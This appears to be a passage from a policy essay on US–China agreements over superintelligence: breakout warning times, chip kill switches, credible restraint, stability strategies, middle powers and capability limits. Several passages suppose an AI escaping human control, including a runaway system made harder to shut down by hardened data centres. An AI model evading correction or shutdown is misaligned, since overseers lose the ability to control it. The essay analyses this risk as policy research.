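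A country could also break out openly by expelling the inspectors and using its declared data centres. A million H100s could in theory finish the training run in six days. To guard against this, countries could keep chips in a few known places where others could disable them. Scher and colleagues also mention giving each superpower a switch that could permanently shut off the other's chips. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give far more warning, since rebuilding might take a decade or more, but it would end most current uses of AI.

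Warning is useful only if the other parties can detect a breakout, decide what to do and act before it succeeds. If that takes them 120 days, they would have 25 days to spare in a 145-day breakout but would be too late to stop a 58-day one. Both breakout times are minimums, because the finished model might not be superintelligent, and its owner would still have to turn it into military power. But nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a superintelligence, so a government could not be sure how much time it had.

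### Promising not to exploit a lead

A leader unwilling to stop could promise not to use its lead to threaten its rivals' survival. Patell and Guest call this restraint and examine how the United States could make such a promise believable even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage.

Spending money on a show of goodwill would not be enough to reassure a rival. Suppose any American government would lose 20 in a preventive war, and an aggressive one that avoided the war would also gain 50 later by dominating its rival. A peaceful government would spend 15 on a gesture that prevented the war, but so would an aggressive one, which has more to gain from avoiding it. The rival therefore could not tell from the gesture which kind of government it faced.

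A deposit works better. If the government hands over assets worth 60 that it loses only by attacking, even an aggressive government does better by keeping its word. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise.

But superintelligence could make domination much more valuable. If it were worth 500, a deposit of 60 would not deter it, and the United States might be able to take the chips back by force. A rival that trusted the current president would also have to worry about the next one, or about how the current one would behave with far more power.

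Some measures would make an attack harder to order. Congress could pass a law giving itself a say before any first strike, but the law would have to cover attacks by AI that might involve no soldiers and end within hours. A 2014 war powers bill would have missed such attacks because it covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. The United States could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into its model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer wants its AI to behave.

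In the strongest version, American AI would refuse to help subjugate another country, no matter who gave the order. Nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse that reliably. The rival would have to confirm that the United States had no secret AI that lacked this restriction, and that nobody could use the AI's inventions to attack without the AI's help. Each generation of AI would also have to pass the restriction on to the next.

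That last requirement brings the two fears into conflict. Safety researchers want to be able to correct an AI's goals, but a lasting guarantee would make some of those goals impossible to change, so developers might be unable to fix a mistake in them. A guarantee strong enough to remove the fear of domination could therefore make loss of control more likely.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which the rival has doubts about the danger. Several weak assurances might then be enough to keep it from attacking, and they might need to last only until it caught up. This hope is reasonable when fear is moderate, but assurances would be least likely to work on the most frightened rivals, which need them most.

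### Stability without limits

Mazarr proposes a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Neither would have to accept a limit on its AI. Each would rely on its own spies for better intelligence on the other's progress, keep investing so that it did not fall far behind, and prepare its society to withstand AI-enabled attacks and accidents. Each would also keep the ability to retaliate if the other broke its promise.

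The AGI Rideout strategy from Frelinger and Mueller also wouldn't change the pace of AI development. It adds preparations to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, so that the United States could survive the transition to AGI whoever developed it first.

A country can begin most of this work without its rival's agreement, which makes these strategies much easier to adopt than a ban. They also suit a world in which AI advances gradually and each side has time to respond. But two of Mazarr's recommendations conflict. He wants each side to know more about its rival's AI, and he also wants the United States to hide and disperse parts of its own. If both countries hid and dispersed parts of their AI, each would know less about the other, and a later agreement based on counting chips would be much harder to check.

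In an essay for Perry World House, Mueller recognises that a state cannot make its AI industry as safe as possible from attack and also reassure its rival by leaving that industry vulnerable. He suggests other reassurances, such as technology exchanges between American and Chinese companies, and thinks they work best when the benefits continue only as long as each side behaves well. A decisive advantage could break that arrangement, because the state that gained it might no longer need the benefits.

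Stability strategies are therefore a sensible precaution against domination, but a much weaker one against losing control of AI. Mazarr wants more work on keeping AI aligned and on detecting accidents early. Still, two well-protected countries could each build a superintelligence that it could not control, and protecting their data centres from attack would make a runaway system harder to shut down.

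### Why a leader might accept parity

The leading country would give up the most under an agreement to limit leads, although it has the least to fear from a rival. In the two-state game, winning is worth 10, parity 0, losing −10 and a catastrophe −100. A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning a race that avoids catastrophe would expect to gain 6 from such a race. It would prefer parity only if it thought that racing carried more than about a 5.7 percent risk of catastrophe, whether from war or from losing control of the AI.

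If the leader's chance of winning fell to 55 percent, a risk of about 1 percent would be enough. So a leader is readier to bargain when its lead is small, which is when its rival has less reason to fear it. If the lead grows large enough to make the rival desperate for an agreement, the leader may see little need for one.

The leading country may still have good reasons to accept limits. A preventive war would be terrible for it even if it won. Patell and Guest note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes arranged its nuclear forces to keep the peace rather than to win a war. The leading country may also doubt that its lead will last. In 1922 Britain, long the strongest naval power, accepted equality in battleships with the United States, which could afford to outbuild it. The United States might make a similar choice if it expected China to catch up. An American government convinced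 that it was about to win would need another reason to stop, most likely fear of losing control of the superintelligence.

### The countries left out

An agreement that kept the United States and China level would leave middle powers such as France, Japan and Brazil with two superpowers to fear instead of one, and would do nothing to keep either from dominating them. American restraint might not help them much either. Patell and Guest define it as not threatening a country's survival, and the United States could keep that promise while a country lost most of its industry and influence.

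The MIRI draft would apply the same training limits to everyone but give the superpowers far more authority. For example, a French university that wanted to train a model for two weeks on 16 H100s would need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors, unless its project qualified for an exemption such as the one for medicine. Each superpower could also veto sales of the Dutch machines that make advanced chips. Other countries could propose amendments, but the council could ignore them.

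Scher and colleagues reply that the agreement needs the two leading powers above all, and that a small council can react quickly. They expect most countries to join for security and access to AI, with sanctions for those that refuse. France could also reasonably prefer this to an uncontrolled race in which it had no say.

The leaders need other countries more than such a bargain suggests. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China paused, the next country might catch up in a couple of years. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, the Netherlands makes essential equipment for chip factories, and South Korea makes much of the memory. All three could demand a share of the benefits or a vote in return for cooperating. The draft allows the council to add members, especially countries with leverage over AI, but only if the United States and China agree.

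Including Taiwan would be especially awkward, since China claims it and would not accept it as an equal party. Taiwan could instead accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

Mueller suggests that a multinational AI project could also reassure China, even if China had no part in it, provided that America's partners seemed able to moderate American behaviour. For that to work, the partners would need real control over the project, such as the power to stop it, and the United States would probably resist giving them that control.

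### Advancing together towards systems nobody controls

An agreement that limited only relative power would allow two countries to both double their AI's capability every month for a year, as long as they stayed level. Each would end up with systems about 4,000 times as capable. If nobody could control AI that capable, the agreement would have prevented either country from dominating the other but allowed a worse disaster.

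Some ways of keeping countries evenly matched could bring that disaster closer. If the leader shared technology so that its rival could keep up, two projects would be near the dangerous level instead of one.

Supporters of such an agreement could answer that rivals who trust each other not to pull ahead have less reason to skimp on safety. Either could propose a pause for safety tests without fearing that the other would use it to gain a lead. This would help a great deal if both sides wanted to pause, but the agreement would not make them pause.

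The same inspectors and lists of chips could later enforce a limit on capability, which is a stronger argument for starting with relative power. Scher and colleagues recommend building up to their full ban in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. The talks begun by the United States and China could be a first such step. But AI would keep advancing between the stages, and each year the companies profiting from it would have more to lose from a halt.

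A better agreement would set both kinds of limit from the beginning. The two countries would stay roughly level up to an agreed level of capability, then stop until both were satisfied that engineers could control systems at the next level. They would still have to agree on where to stop, and the government less worried about losing control of AI would want to go further.
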